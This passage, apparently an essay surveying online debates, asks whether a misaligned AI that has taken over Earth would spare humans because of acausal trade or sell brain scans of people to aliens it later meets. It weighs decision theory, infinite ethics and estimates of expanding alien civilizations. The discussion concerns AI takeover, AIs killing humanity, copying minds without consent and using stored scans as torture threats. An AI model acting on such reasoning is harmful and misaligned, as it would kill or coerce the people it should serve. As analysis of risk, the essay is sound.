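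One reply to *Help me understand how do multiverse acausal trades work*, a question on LessWrong, argues that such agents will die out because they cannot cooperate in games like the one with the twins. But they can cooperate if each can read the other's code and promises to help if the other does, because each promise then affects what the other does. This does not work with payers in another branch, who can only guess at the AI's promise. Training may also favour causal reasoning. Bell and colleagues showed in 2021 that, under some assumptions, a common family of training methods can only settle on taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

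### Caring about what you can never affect

People also disagree about whether distant things matter. Two commenters debated this under *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. The one who would gladly take a guaranteed future of 100 million people said they care only about things that have some causal connection to their own life. The other imagined a universe with two planets and no spaceships, where someone on the far planet is horribly tortured for thousands of years and you can neither help them nor ever find out. This commenter would still strongly prefer that the torture not happen, and thought just about everyone would agree.

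The first commenter answered that almost every culture has put family, friends and neighbours ahead of strangers, and that most people do little for strangers they will never meet. Evolution explains kindness towards relatives and one's own tribe more easily than kindness towards everyone. Someone with a button that would end the torture would have a reason to press it, but the button is itself a causal connection, and so is thinking about the victim. People can think about only so many victims in any detail, so a button that saves a billion people is worth virtually the same as one that saves a million.

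This behaviour shows that concern weakens with distance, while the torture example suggests that it need not fall to zero. An AI's concern could work the same way. If distant paperclips mattered to it as distant strangers matter to the first commenter, ten planets of paperclips might be worth something, but a trillion planets would be worth hardly any more. Such a payment might persuade the AI to give up one star system, but it could never make up for a year's delay, which by Matolcsi's upper estimate would lose the AI about 10^14 planets out of 10^22.

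The first commenter would also make a large sacrifice for faraway people so that those people would save the commenter's loved ones if the situations were reversed. A person can therefore make sacrifices for distant people without valuing them for their own sake, because the person's own friends and family survive in return. The AI would get its paperclips only in places it can't reach, so it has to value distant paperclips for their own sake.

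### Ten more planets in an infinite universe

Even an AI that wants paperclips everywhere may have trouble counting them. If space is infinite and full of duplicate Earths, those Earths already hold infinitely many paperclips, so ten more planets of paperclips would not change the total.

Bostrom described the moral version of this problem in *Infinite Ethics* (2011). If the world contains infinitely many happy and unhappy people, it already contains infinite good and infinite bad. One person can change these totals by only a finite amount, which in ordinary arithmetic leaves an infinite total the same. A theory that tells you to maximize the total good then seems to imply that what you do never matters. Bostrom calls this "infinitarian paralysis".

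By the same arithmetic, an AI that has no reason to spare people for ten more planets of paperclips also has no reason to kill them for one more planet, or to take over the world at all. If an AI has taken over and is making paperclips, it must either count them in some other way or not believe that the universe is infinite.

Infinity can also be a problem in a small universe. A commenter under Soares's post notes that if an AI's utility can grow without limit, its expected utility is undefined under the usual way of assigning probabilities to hypotheses. That method gives a hypothesis n binary digits long a probability of roughly one in 2^n. The phrase "ten to the power of ten to the power of ten to the power of ten paperclips" takes fewer than 600 binary digits, so its probability is around one in 10^178. But the number of paperclips is so much larger than 10^178 that this hypothesis adds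 far more to the expected utility than any ordinary one. Longer phrases add even more, so the sum never converges.

Bostrom calls a related failure "fanaticism", in which a tiny chance of an infinite gain outweighs any certain finite gain. A fanatical AI would ignore an offer of ten planets if it saw any chance of infinitely many elsewhere.

An upper limit on utility would avoid this, but the closer the AI is to its limit, the less it gains from another planet. If it believes that the universe already holds nearly all the paperclips it could care about, the payment adds very little to its utility. Losing the Earth would also reduce its utility very little, so a limit need not stop the bargain.

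### Ways of counting that let a payment register

Suppose the AI cares less about paperclips the farther away they are, so that they lose half their value with every radius of the observable universe. Their total value is then finite, because value falls faster with distance than the number of planets grows. But a duplicate Earth that matches ours on a hundred even-odds facts is about 2,300 radii away, and payments there would count for less than one part in 10^690 of their full value. Alien payers could be much closer. If each volume the size of the observable universe has one civilization that builds AI, and one in a hundred of those succeeds, the nearest payer is likely to be four or five radii away, and its paperclips would keep about 4% of their value.

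A second approach measures the average density of paperclips over larger and larger spheres. One payment of ten planets leaves this average unchanged, because it is a finite gain in an infinite space. But the bargain would involve infinitely many AIs and infinitely many payers. Suppose that in 1,000 typical worlds, humans keep control of 100 and AIs win the other 900. If each AI gives up one planet and the humans in each of their worlds pay ten, the AIs lose 900 planets and get 1,000 back. Paperclips become slightly denser throughout space, so the AI gains. The payment condition already compares worlds in this way, so it needs no change.

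This helps only if the AI considers what follows from a whole policy. An AI that looks only at what it causes can change only a finite number of planets, so none of its choices affect the average, and it is paralysed again. A commenter on *ECL potential objections and FAQ*, a page on evidential cooperation in large worlds, argues that acausal influence would probably dominate under a reasonable way of adding up infinite value, because the effect of a choice correlated with those of similar agents everywhere is multiplied across the universe. The commenter does not say which method is reasonable, though the average is one example.

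In 1997 the philosophers Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed comparing two infinite worlds over growing regions instead of comparing their totals. Suppose one AI spares the Earth and a trading partner makes ten planets of paperclips in return. Any region large enough to contain both places has nine more planets of paperclips than it would without the bargain, so the world with the bargain is better by the AI's values, even though both totals are infinite. If infinitely many AIs make the bargain, the answer can depend on which places are added to the region first. Using growing spheres settles the order within a single infinite space, but physicists have no agreed order for counting across pocket universes.

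An AI could also give every place a weight, with the weights adding up to at most one. In a scheme that Dai suggested in the late 1990s but has since rejected, a place's weight halves for every extra binary digit in the shortest description that picks it out. Picking one planet out of 2^100 takes about 100 digits, so each planet's weight is tiny. But a planet where humans won generally takes about as many digits to pick out as one where an AI won. Payments and losses of the same size then count about equally, and the payment condition holds again, with p as a share of the weight. A place's weight depends on the language of the descriptions, and an AI might use a different language from the payers.

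Greenblatt expects the problem to have a solution of roughly this kind, based on some notion of how real each place is. He thinks payers would then have to offer more to save people in places with more weight. Bostrom is less hopeful. He found that the repairs he considered worked only partly and had serious side effects.

| How the AI counts paperclips | One payment of ten planets | A policy followed by infinitely many AIs and payers |
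|---|---|---|
| Simple total | Changes nothing | Changes nothing |
| Value halves with each radius of distance | Counts a little if the payer is nearby | Counts a little if some payers are nearby |
| Average over growing spheres | Changes nothing | Counts in full |
| Comparison over growing regions | Counts in full | Counts in full if the regions are spheres |
| Weights that add up to at most one | Counts, with a tiny weight | Counts in full |

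The simulation version depends on there being more simulated worlds than real ones, and Matolcsi concedes that such simple counting may not be valid in an infinite universe. He falls back on the real planets under a false sky, because he finds it hard to imagine why those would count for less than the Earth.

### Why Everett branches look easier to count

Branch weights add up to one without anyone having to choose a rule, so averaging over branches doesn't require dividing infinity by infinity. Suppose humans win if the photon passes through the mirror, with a weight of 0.36, and the AI wins if it bounces off, with a weight of 0.64. If humans give the AI ten planets when they win and the AI gives up one when it wins, the average number of paperclip planets rises by 3.6 and falls by 0.64, a net gain of 2.96.

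However, this works only if each branch contains a finite number of paperclips. If space is infinite, every branch already has infinitely many, and averaging infinite numbers is as unhelpful as summing them. Trade between branches then needs the same fixes as trade between duplicate Earths. Alternatively, the AI could count only the part of each branch that a civilization from Earth could reach, which is finite. It would be odd, though not inconsistent, for an AI to care about places in other branches, which it cannot reach, while ignoring the unreachable places in its own.

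### Worlds that are merely possible

Suppose many-worlds is false, space is finite, and there are no aliens. Humans had a 10% chance of keeping control of their AI, but they lost control. Then nobody anywhere will ever make paperclips in return for the AI sparing them.

Matolcsi first assumed that acausal trade relied on some kind of multiverse, but he accepted a commenter's point that a roughly updateless AI needs none if it has a reasonable prior (the probabilities it starts with, before seeing any evidence). As in the coin-toss problem, the AI judges a policy by its expected value before the outcome is known. If human winners would give the AI a fraction f, and a winning AI would give up a fraction c, the policy's expected value to the AI is 0.1 × f − 0.9 × c. If that is positive, an updateless AI keeps to the policy after it wins. The payment condition is unchanged, except that p is now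 the probability that humans would succeed instead of the share of worlds where they did.

The AI would be sparing real people in exchange for paperclips that were not real. If humans had won, they would have had to give up real planets for people who had never been in danger. If the AI expected human winners to see no point in this, f would be zero and there would be no deal.

Much depends on what makes a prior reasonable. *In defense of open minded UDT* quotes a comment objecting that an updateless agent with a broad prior will end up obeying "random imperatives from imaginary Gods", because its prior includes a god who would have rewarded it for obeying. The reply is that ordinary agents have the same problem. Someone convinced from the start that a god will reward them after death for never eating apples will never eat one, since nothing they see can prove them wrong. But an ordinary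 agent can drop beliefs that its observations contradict, while an updateless agent keeps giving weight to gods it has already ruled out.

An AI that did this could receive competing offers from every world in its prior, and the worlds it had wrongly thought likely would have the most influence. Human winners would also have to guess what probability the AI had given them. Another reply to *Help me understand how do multiverse acausal trades work* doubts that there is an objective prior over all mathematically describable universes, and questions whether we should care about those universes at all.

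### DiGiovanni and Dai on the real world

DiGiovanni, who would not hand over the money at the cash machine, cares only about the real world. He thinks people usually defend caring about non-existent worlds by saying that a rational person's choices should be consistent over time, a rule he does not accept. He concludes that pretending to have preferences he doesn't have would be a mistake. An AI that agreed with him would take the Earth, because once it had won, it would receive no payment in the real world for sparing the planet.

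Dai found it puzzling that DiGiovanni's earlier self would sometimes want to bind his later self, for instance by forcing himself to pay the driver who rescues him from the desert. If both selves care about the same single world, Dai argues, the later self knows more about that world and should be better placed to choose. Dai thinks the binding would make more sense if many worlds were real and each self cared only about those it might still be in, because the two selves would then have different values. But he finds caring only about those worlds a strange way to be altruistic.

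DiGiovanni answered that his two selves have different incentives, because only the earlier one still needs the driver to predict that he will pay. He would not call this a difference in values, and he doesn't find it counterintuitive.

Dai's question shows that DiGiovanni's view has a drawback, since his earlier self would give something up to restrict his later self's choices, but it does not show that the view is mistaken. Dai isn't sure that agents should be updateless either. He says that if his future self follows something like the theory, it will be because that self thinks it is right. He also says he would be even less willing to endorse building it into AIs, which might then never abandon it.

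Someone who builds a machine to play the coin game and will keep its winnings has good reason to make it pay on tails, but the machine may have no such reason when asked for $100 after the coin has landed. Nobody would have designed a misaligned AI to trade with merely possible people, so whether it would do so may depend on habits that training happened to give it.

### If success was logically impossible

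In the coin game, the coin could have come up heads. Similarly, humans who lost control of their AI through bad luck could have kept it, and we can coherently describe what they would then have paid. But if alignment is mathematically impossible, no possible world contains humans who solved it, just as no possible world contains a pi with different digits.

Even if every universe that mathematics can describe is real, as some people believe, the theorem would hold in all of them, so only civilizations that never built such an AI could pay.

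If an AI gave humans a 10% chance of success before it discovered the theorem, it could keep using that figure afterwards, as Greenblatt would with the digit of pi. It would then spare people on the same terms as if humans had merely been unlucky. If it instead uses what it now knows, the chance is zero and it will not give up even one star system.

Continuing to use the old figure raises a problem that the coin does not, because the AI has to work out what human winners would have paid in a world where the theorem is false. It cannot simply assume that the theorem is false and calculate the consequences, since anything follows from a contradiction. It needs a way to change one mathematical fact while leaving intact the ones that human brains and computers depend on. Soares lists this among the missing pieces of his own decision theory, in a footnote to *Decision theory does not imply that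 we get to have nice things*. Until someone supplies such a method, the size of the payment from that world is undefined.

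## Aliens the AI could meet and sell to

Soares thinks people who hope for rescue by trade should first consider a simpler kind of buyer, aliens the AI could meet. An AI that has killed everyone on Earth will spread through space and may eventually run into another civilization that is also spreading. If the AI has kept scans of human brains and the aliens are kind, it can sell them the scans. The aliens could then run the scans as living minds and give them somewhere to live.

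### A sale without acausal trade

At a shared border, the two sides can talk, inspect the goods and hand over the payment. This trade is possible even if many-worlds is false and space is finite, as long as space is big enough to contain a neighbour. It is also possible if humans are certain to fail in every branch, since the buyers are another species. The AI doesn't need an unusual decision theory. An AI that considers only what its actions cause has a reason to keep the scans, because keeping them could cause a payment. An AI that wants only paperclips it can reach has the same reason.

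Aliens at the border also have an easier job than distant buyers because they can ask the AI what it wants. Distant buyers don't know, so they have to spread their resources over many possible goals. Soares says in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* that the aliens could spend their resources on "paperclips specifically, rather than a broad basket of goals".

He prefers this version mainly because it makes the assumptions easy to see. Both hopes need aliens who care about strangers and will build paperclips to save them. In the distant version, the aliens must also predict the AI correctly, and the AI must be able to confirm that they will build the paperclips. Soares thinks these extra steps add nothing to the hope and make it easier to overlook that aliens may be very unlikely to be nice. He also denies that humans would be trading with the AI, since they would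 have lost everything and would be relying on the competence and compassion of aliens.

The local version has the disadvantage that the AI can sell only to neighbours it can meet in person, and they may not be kind. An infinite universe contains kind aliens somewhere, even if they are extremely rare.

### The cost of keeping the scans

Storing the scans would take very little matter. In 2024 researchers at Harvard and Google published a map of about a cubic millimetre of human brain, made from 1.4 petabytes of microscope images. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 1.8 × 10^21 bytes. DNA can in theory hold that much in about four grams, so scans of eight billion people would weigh about 32,000 tonnes, or four parts in 10^46 of the matter in the star systems the AI could reach. Nobody knows whether such images would be enough to revive a person, but even scans a billion times larger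 would take a negligible share of that matter. Running the scans would take more resources, but Redwood Research estimates that giving people an entire star would, in the long term, use far less than one part in 10^20 of all galactic resources.

The AI loses more by pausing to collect and scan people before its factories make the Earth uninhabitable. Redwood guesses that keeping people only as scans would take about a trillionth of an AI's resources. Keeping them alive in shelters would take more, and preserving the Earth would take more still, though probably less than a billionth.

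The AI also has to be patient. Suppose it values paperclips made next year at one millionth less than paperclips made this year. A payment that arrives in 200 million years is then worth about one part in 10^87 of its face value, and the AI won't bother with the scans. If the discount is one billionth a year, the payment keeps about 80% of its value.

People who die before the AI can scan them are lost in any case. Redwood guesses that if the AI's later industrial growth doesn't wipe people out, the takeover itself will kill about a quarter of them on average.

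### Why expanding aliens might be common

The best-known estimate of when we would meet aliens starts from the "hard steps" model, which the physicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983. The model assumes that life must pass through several very unlikely steps, such as the origin of life and the first complex cells, to produce a technological species. Each step would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance that a planet has completed n steps by time t then grows in proportion to t^n. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce a civilization.

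Small red stars shine for trillions of years, so if their planets are habitable, most civilizations should appear in the distant future, and we are surprisingly early. Robin Hanson and colleagues calculated in 2021 that more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

Hanson and colleagues explain this with a deadline. Some civilizations expand quickly, visibly change the space they occupy, and stop new civilizations from arising there. Any civilization that evolves independently must therefore do so before the expanding ones fill the universe. The model has three parameters. Hanson and colleagues estimate the number of hard steps from the history of life on Earth, and the rate at which expanding civilizations appear by assuming that our date is a typical time for one to start.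 They estimate the speed of expansion from the fact that we see no such civilizations in the sky.

If a civilization a billion light-years away expands at half the speed of light, we see it for a billion years before it reaches us. At 90% of the speed of light, we get only about 110 million years of warning. Both figures ignore the expansion of the universe. So if there are aliens, seeing none fits fast expansion much better than slow expansion.

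The model implies that expanding civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, and that we could meet them in about 200 million to 2 billion years. Each civilization would eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If the roughly 15 billion galaxies within our reach are spread evenly, territories of that size would have a radius of about 300 million to 2 billion light-years.

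### Reasons to doubt the estimate

The model's case for these aliens rests on our early date, so any other explanation of that date weakens it. Daniel Mills and colleagues offered one in their 2025 reassessment of the hard-steps model in *Science Advances*, proposing that there may have been no hard steps. Humans need an atmosphere rich in oxygen, and the Earth has had one for only a small part of its history. If earlier stages also had to wait for the right conditions, the planet's slow development set the pace of evolution, and luck mattered less.

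Supporters of hard steps point out that some important changes, such as the origin of complex cells, seem to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues reply that similar changes may have happened several times, with all but one of the lineages dying out, or that the first lineage to succeed may have prevented others from doing so. They suggest ways to test this but don't estimate how many civilizations exist.

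If they are right, technological species may be much more common than Carter thought. But their argument also removes the power law that made us look early, and so removes Hanson's reason for a deadline. Common aliens would also make it harder to explain why we see no sign of them. A 2015 search of about 100,000 nearby galaxies found none giving off the heat we would expect if a civilization were using most of the galaxy's starlight.

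People usually estimate the number of civilizations by multiplying best guesses for factors such as the share of planets on which life begins. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, uses a simple example to show why this is misleading. Suppose there are nine factors, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the average of 0.1 for each gives one civilization per billion stars, or about a hundred in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, so an empty galaxy seems practically impossible. But if you draw the nine factors at random many times, the galaxy is empty in about one case in five, because a few very small factors are enough to make the product tiny.

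They then used the actual range of scientific opinion, including their own model of how life might begin, whose uncertainty spans many orders of magnitude. Given that we see no aliens, they found a 53–99.6% chance that we are alone in our galaxy and a 39–85% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. An AI that accepted these figures would think it quite likely that there were no aliens to sell to.

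Later work on Hanson's model shows that the answer also depends on how people reason from their own existence. Tristan Cook rebuilt the model in 2022 with a range of values for each input, and his results varied greatly with the method of reasoning. One method is to treat your existence as evidence that observers like you are common. S. Jay Olson and Ord argued in 2021 that this can make finding buyers look less likely, because it suggests that few young civilizations survive to expand. Those that expand take the room that others need, so young civilizations like ours are most common where few expand.

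### When and where they would meet

The expansion of the universe limits how far apart two civilizations can start and still meet. Something that leaves Earth today at almost the speed of light can reach places that are now up to about 16.5 billion light-years away. Two civilizations that both set out today at that speed can meet only if their homes are now less than 33 billion light-years apart. If both travel at half the speed of light, the limit is about 16.5 billion light-years.

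The table gives the time until the borders meet under the standard model of cosmology, assuming that both sides start now.

| Distance between homes today | Both expand at half the speed of light | Both expand at almost the speed of light |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million light-years | 100 million years | 50 million years |
| 1 billion light-years | 1 billion years | 500 million years |
| 10 billion light-years | 16 billion years | 6 billion years |
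| 20 billion light-years | Never | 16 billion years |
| 35 billion light-years | Never | Never |

The first row is Matolcsi's minimum distance to the nearest expanding aliens. The second falls within Hanson's range. In Hanson's model, many aliens have a long head start, so they could come from farther away and still arrive just as soon.

If ships travel at nearly the speed of light, a meeting is possible within a sphere that has about 36% of the volume of the observable universe. At half the speed of light, the sphere has about 4%. Sandberg and colleagues think we may well be alone in the observable universe. Even if they are wrong, the nearest aliens could be too far away to meet. Two AIs that started 50 billion light-years apart could trade only acausally, which Soares wanted to avoid.

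### Would a neighbour pay enough?

Most neighbours may be misaligned AIs themselves. Soares was willing to accept that evolved life keeps control about 1% of the time. If space is full of expanding civilizations that all started at about the same time and spread at the same speed, each has about 15 neighbours on average. The chance that at least one of the 15 is still controlled by the species that evolved there is about 14% at Soares's figure, and practically 100% at Greenblatt's first guess of 50%.

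The first buyer need not care about humans. Redwood's notes mention trade through intermediaries, so a neighbouring AI could buy the scans to resell them to someone kinder further away. Each intermediary would want a share of the payment and would add to the delay.

One commenter on Redwood's notes thought a young AI should assign about a 10% chance to meeting aliens. If evolved life runs 1% of the alien civilizations it might meet, the chance of a suitable buyer is one in a thousand. The next table uses that chance for the sparse case and the 14% figure for the crowded case, along with Redwood's guesses for what the AI gives up. It shows how much the buyer must pay for the AI to break even on average, as a share of everything the AI owns.

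| What the AI does for the buyers | Crowded universe (14% chance of a buyer) | Sparse universe (0.1% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps scans (a trillionth) | 1 in 140 billion | 1 in a billion |
| Also keeps the Earth and its people (up to a billionth more) | A further 1 in 140 million | A further 1 in a million |

Neighbours would also increase the loss from delay, since they could take territory the AI was slow to claim. At Matolcsi's upper bound, the AI loses 50 times as much per year of delay as it would from cosmic expansion alone. Multiplying both entries in the crowded column by 50 still leaves them below the millionth that Greenblatt expects evolved life to spend on rescues.

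If Redwood is roughly right about what an AI would give up to keep scans or living people, an AI that values distant paperclips in the far future has good reason to keep the scans. It has good reason to keep the people alive only if buyers offer much more for them than for scans. If Habryka is right that sparing the Earth would lose the AI a substantial part of the future, no plausible extra offer would be enough to justify keeping the people alive, though the AI might still keep the scans.

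### What the buyers would receive

Kind aliens may have little reason to pay more for living people than for scans of them. One commenter pointed out that aliens who want humans to have their solar system back could build a similar one and restore the people there. Only buyers who insist on the original would refuse a scan. Others might prefer a scan, because a population left alone on one planet for millions of years could have changed in ways they dislike. Collectors who are curious about humans might also want a perfect copy to study. An AI that keeps scans can sell to nearly all of these buyers, including several at once.

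The long wait is another reason to prefer scans to a living population. A typical mammal species lasts a million or two years, so a population that waited 200 million years for a buyer would probably no longer be human, while the scans would still be of people alive today. In roughly a billion years the Sun will be bright enough to make the Earth uninhabitable, so in the later part of Hanson's range somebody would also have to move the people or shade the planet.

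Another commenter suggested a space station with an apartment for each person, which would be a compromise between scans and a preserved Earth. It would take about 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, one billionth of the Earth's volume, or 125 cubic metres for each of eight billion people. The AI would still have to move everyone there, and the residents might have to live on it for hundreds of millions of years.

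Humans might face the same choice if they met weaker aliens. A commenter estimated that keeping one person comfortably alive takes matter equal to a hundred times the person's weight, and that this matter could in principle perform about 10^39 operations a second. All of today's computers together would need about three billion years to match one second of that. He thought this ruled out biological humans after a takeover. Greenblatt's side argued that humans who came across a planet of aliens probably wouldn't destroy them for a gain so small compared with everything else humans owned. Someone replied that humans might well scan such aliens without permission, because the same resources could then support many more minds. Kind buyers who thought that way would see little wrong with an AI that had already done the same.

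Some buyers would be cruel and might alter people's minds before running them. An AI that holds scans of people could also threaten to torture them unless somebody pays. Redwood's notes mention threats as one way people could end up worse off than dead. Kind aliens who refuse on principle to give in to threats would leave those people in the AI's hands.

### Soares and Yudkowsky since their book

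*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Soares and Yudkowsky, 2025) argues that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. A page in its online supplement, *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, includes a parable in which such an AI spreads at close to the speed of light and tears apart stars with young alien civilizations around them, killing the aliens and their children. On this view, only aliens strong enough to defend their territory could buy scans, and the AI would kill weaker species in its path. People who care about aliens therefore have another reason not to build it.

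The supplement also predicts that an AI would have little interest in us for our own sake. *Resources for Chapter 5* says that humans are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem, and *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?* adds that an AI that valued fascination would probably have better options. An AI could still sell something it doesn't value for its own sake, but these points make it less likely that aliens would buy out of mere curiosity, because they might also find something better to spend their resources on.

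Soares discussed the sale in a reply to critics who thought the book's title too strong. He was sceptical of anyone who put its chance above 50%, because it is one specific outcome among many. He also expects most versions to include a step that most people would call death. If several buyers own copies of someone, or a copy first wakes in an alien zoo billions of years later, it is hard to say whether that person has survived. He is happy to acknowledge the possibility of a sale, but he doesn't think every explanation of the basic danger needs to mention it.

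Redwood's notes dispute the claim that everyone would almost certainly die. They put the chance of human extinction after an AI takeover at about 25%, and expected deaths at about half of the people alive. The notes count a scan made without permission as a death unless the person would accept it on reflection, so the same sale could count as saving one person and killing another. The estimate combines several motives, including the AI's own kindness, acausal trade, and trade with aliens met in space. In later comments, the author put the chance that some form of trade would give an AI enough reason to keep humans alive at about 75%, provided that the AI cares about such trade and nobody offers it more for something else. One commenter thought even 10% was too high for the chance that trade leads to people straightforwardly surviving.

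Some of this disagreement is about how to make the case in public. One critic said that people who claim an AI will kill literally everyone should be able to defend the claim against objections like this one, or allies will keep their distance. Another participant thought most people would consider being stored as a scan, at the mercy of whoever owned it, as bad as being killed or worse, and would see the objection as a quibble.

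Soares and his critics agree that the sale would recover very little of what humanity had lost. The AI would keep its territory, except for any small part it had set aside for people. In Soares's version, the survivors would live in a small part of the aliens' territory, on whatever terms the aliens chose.
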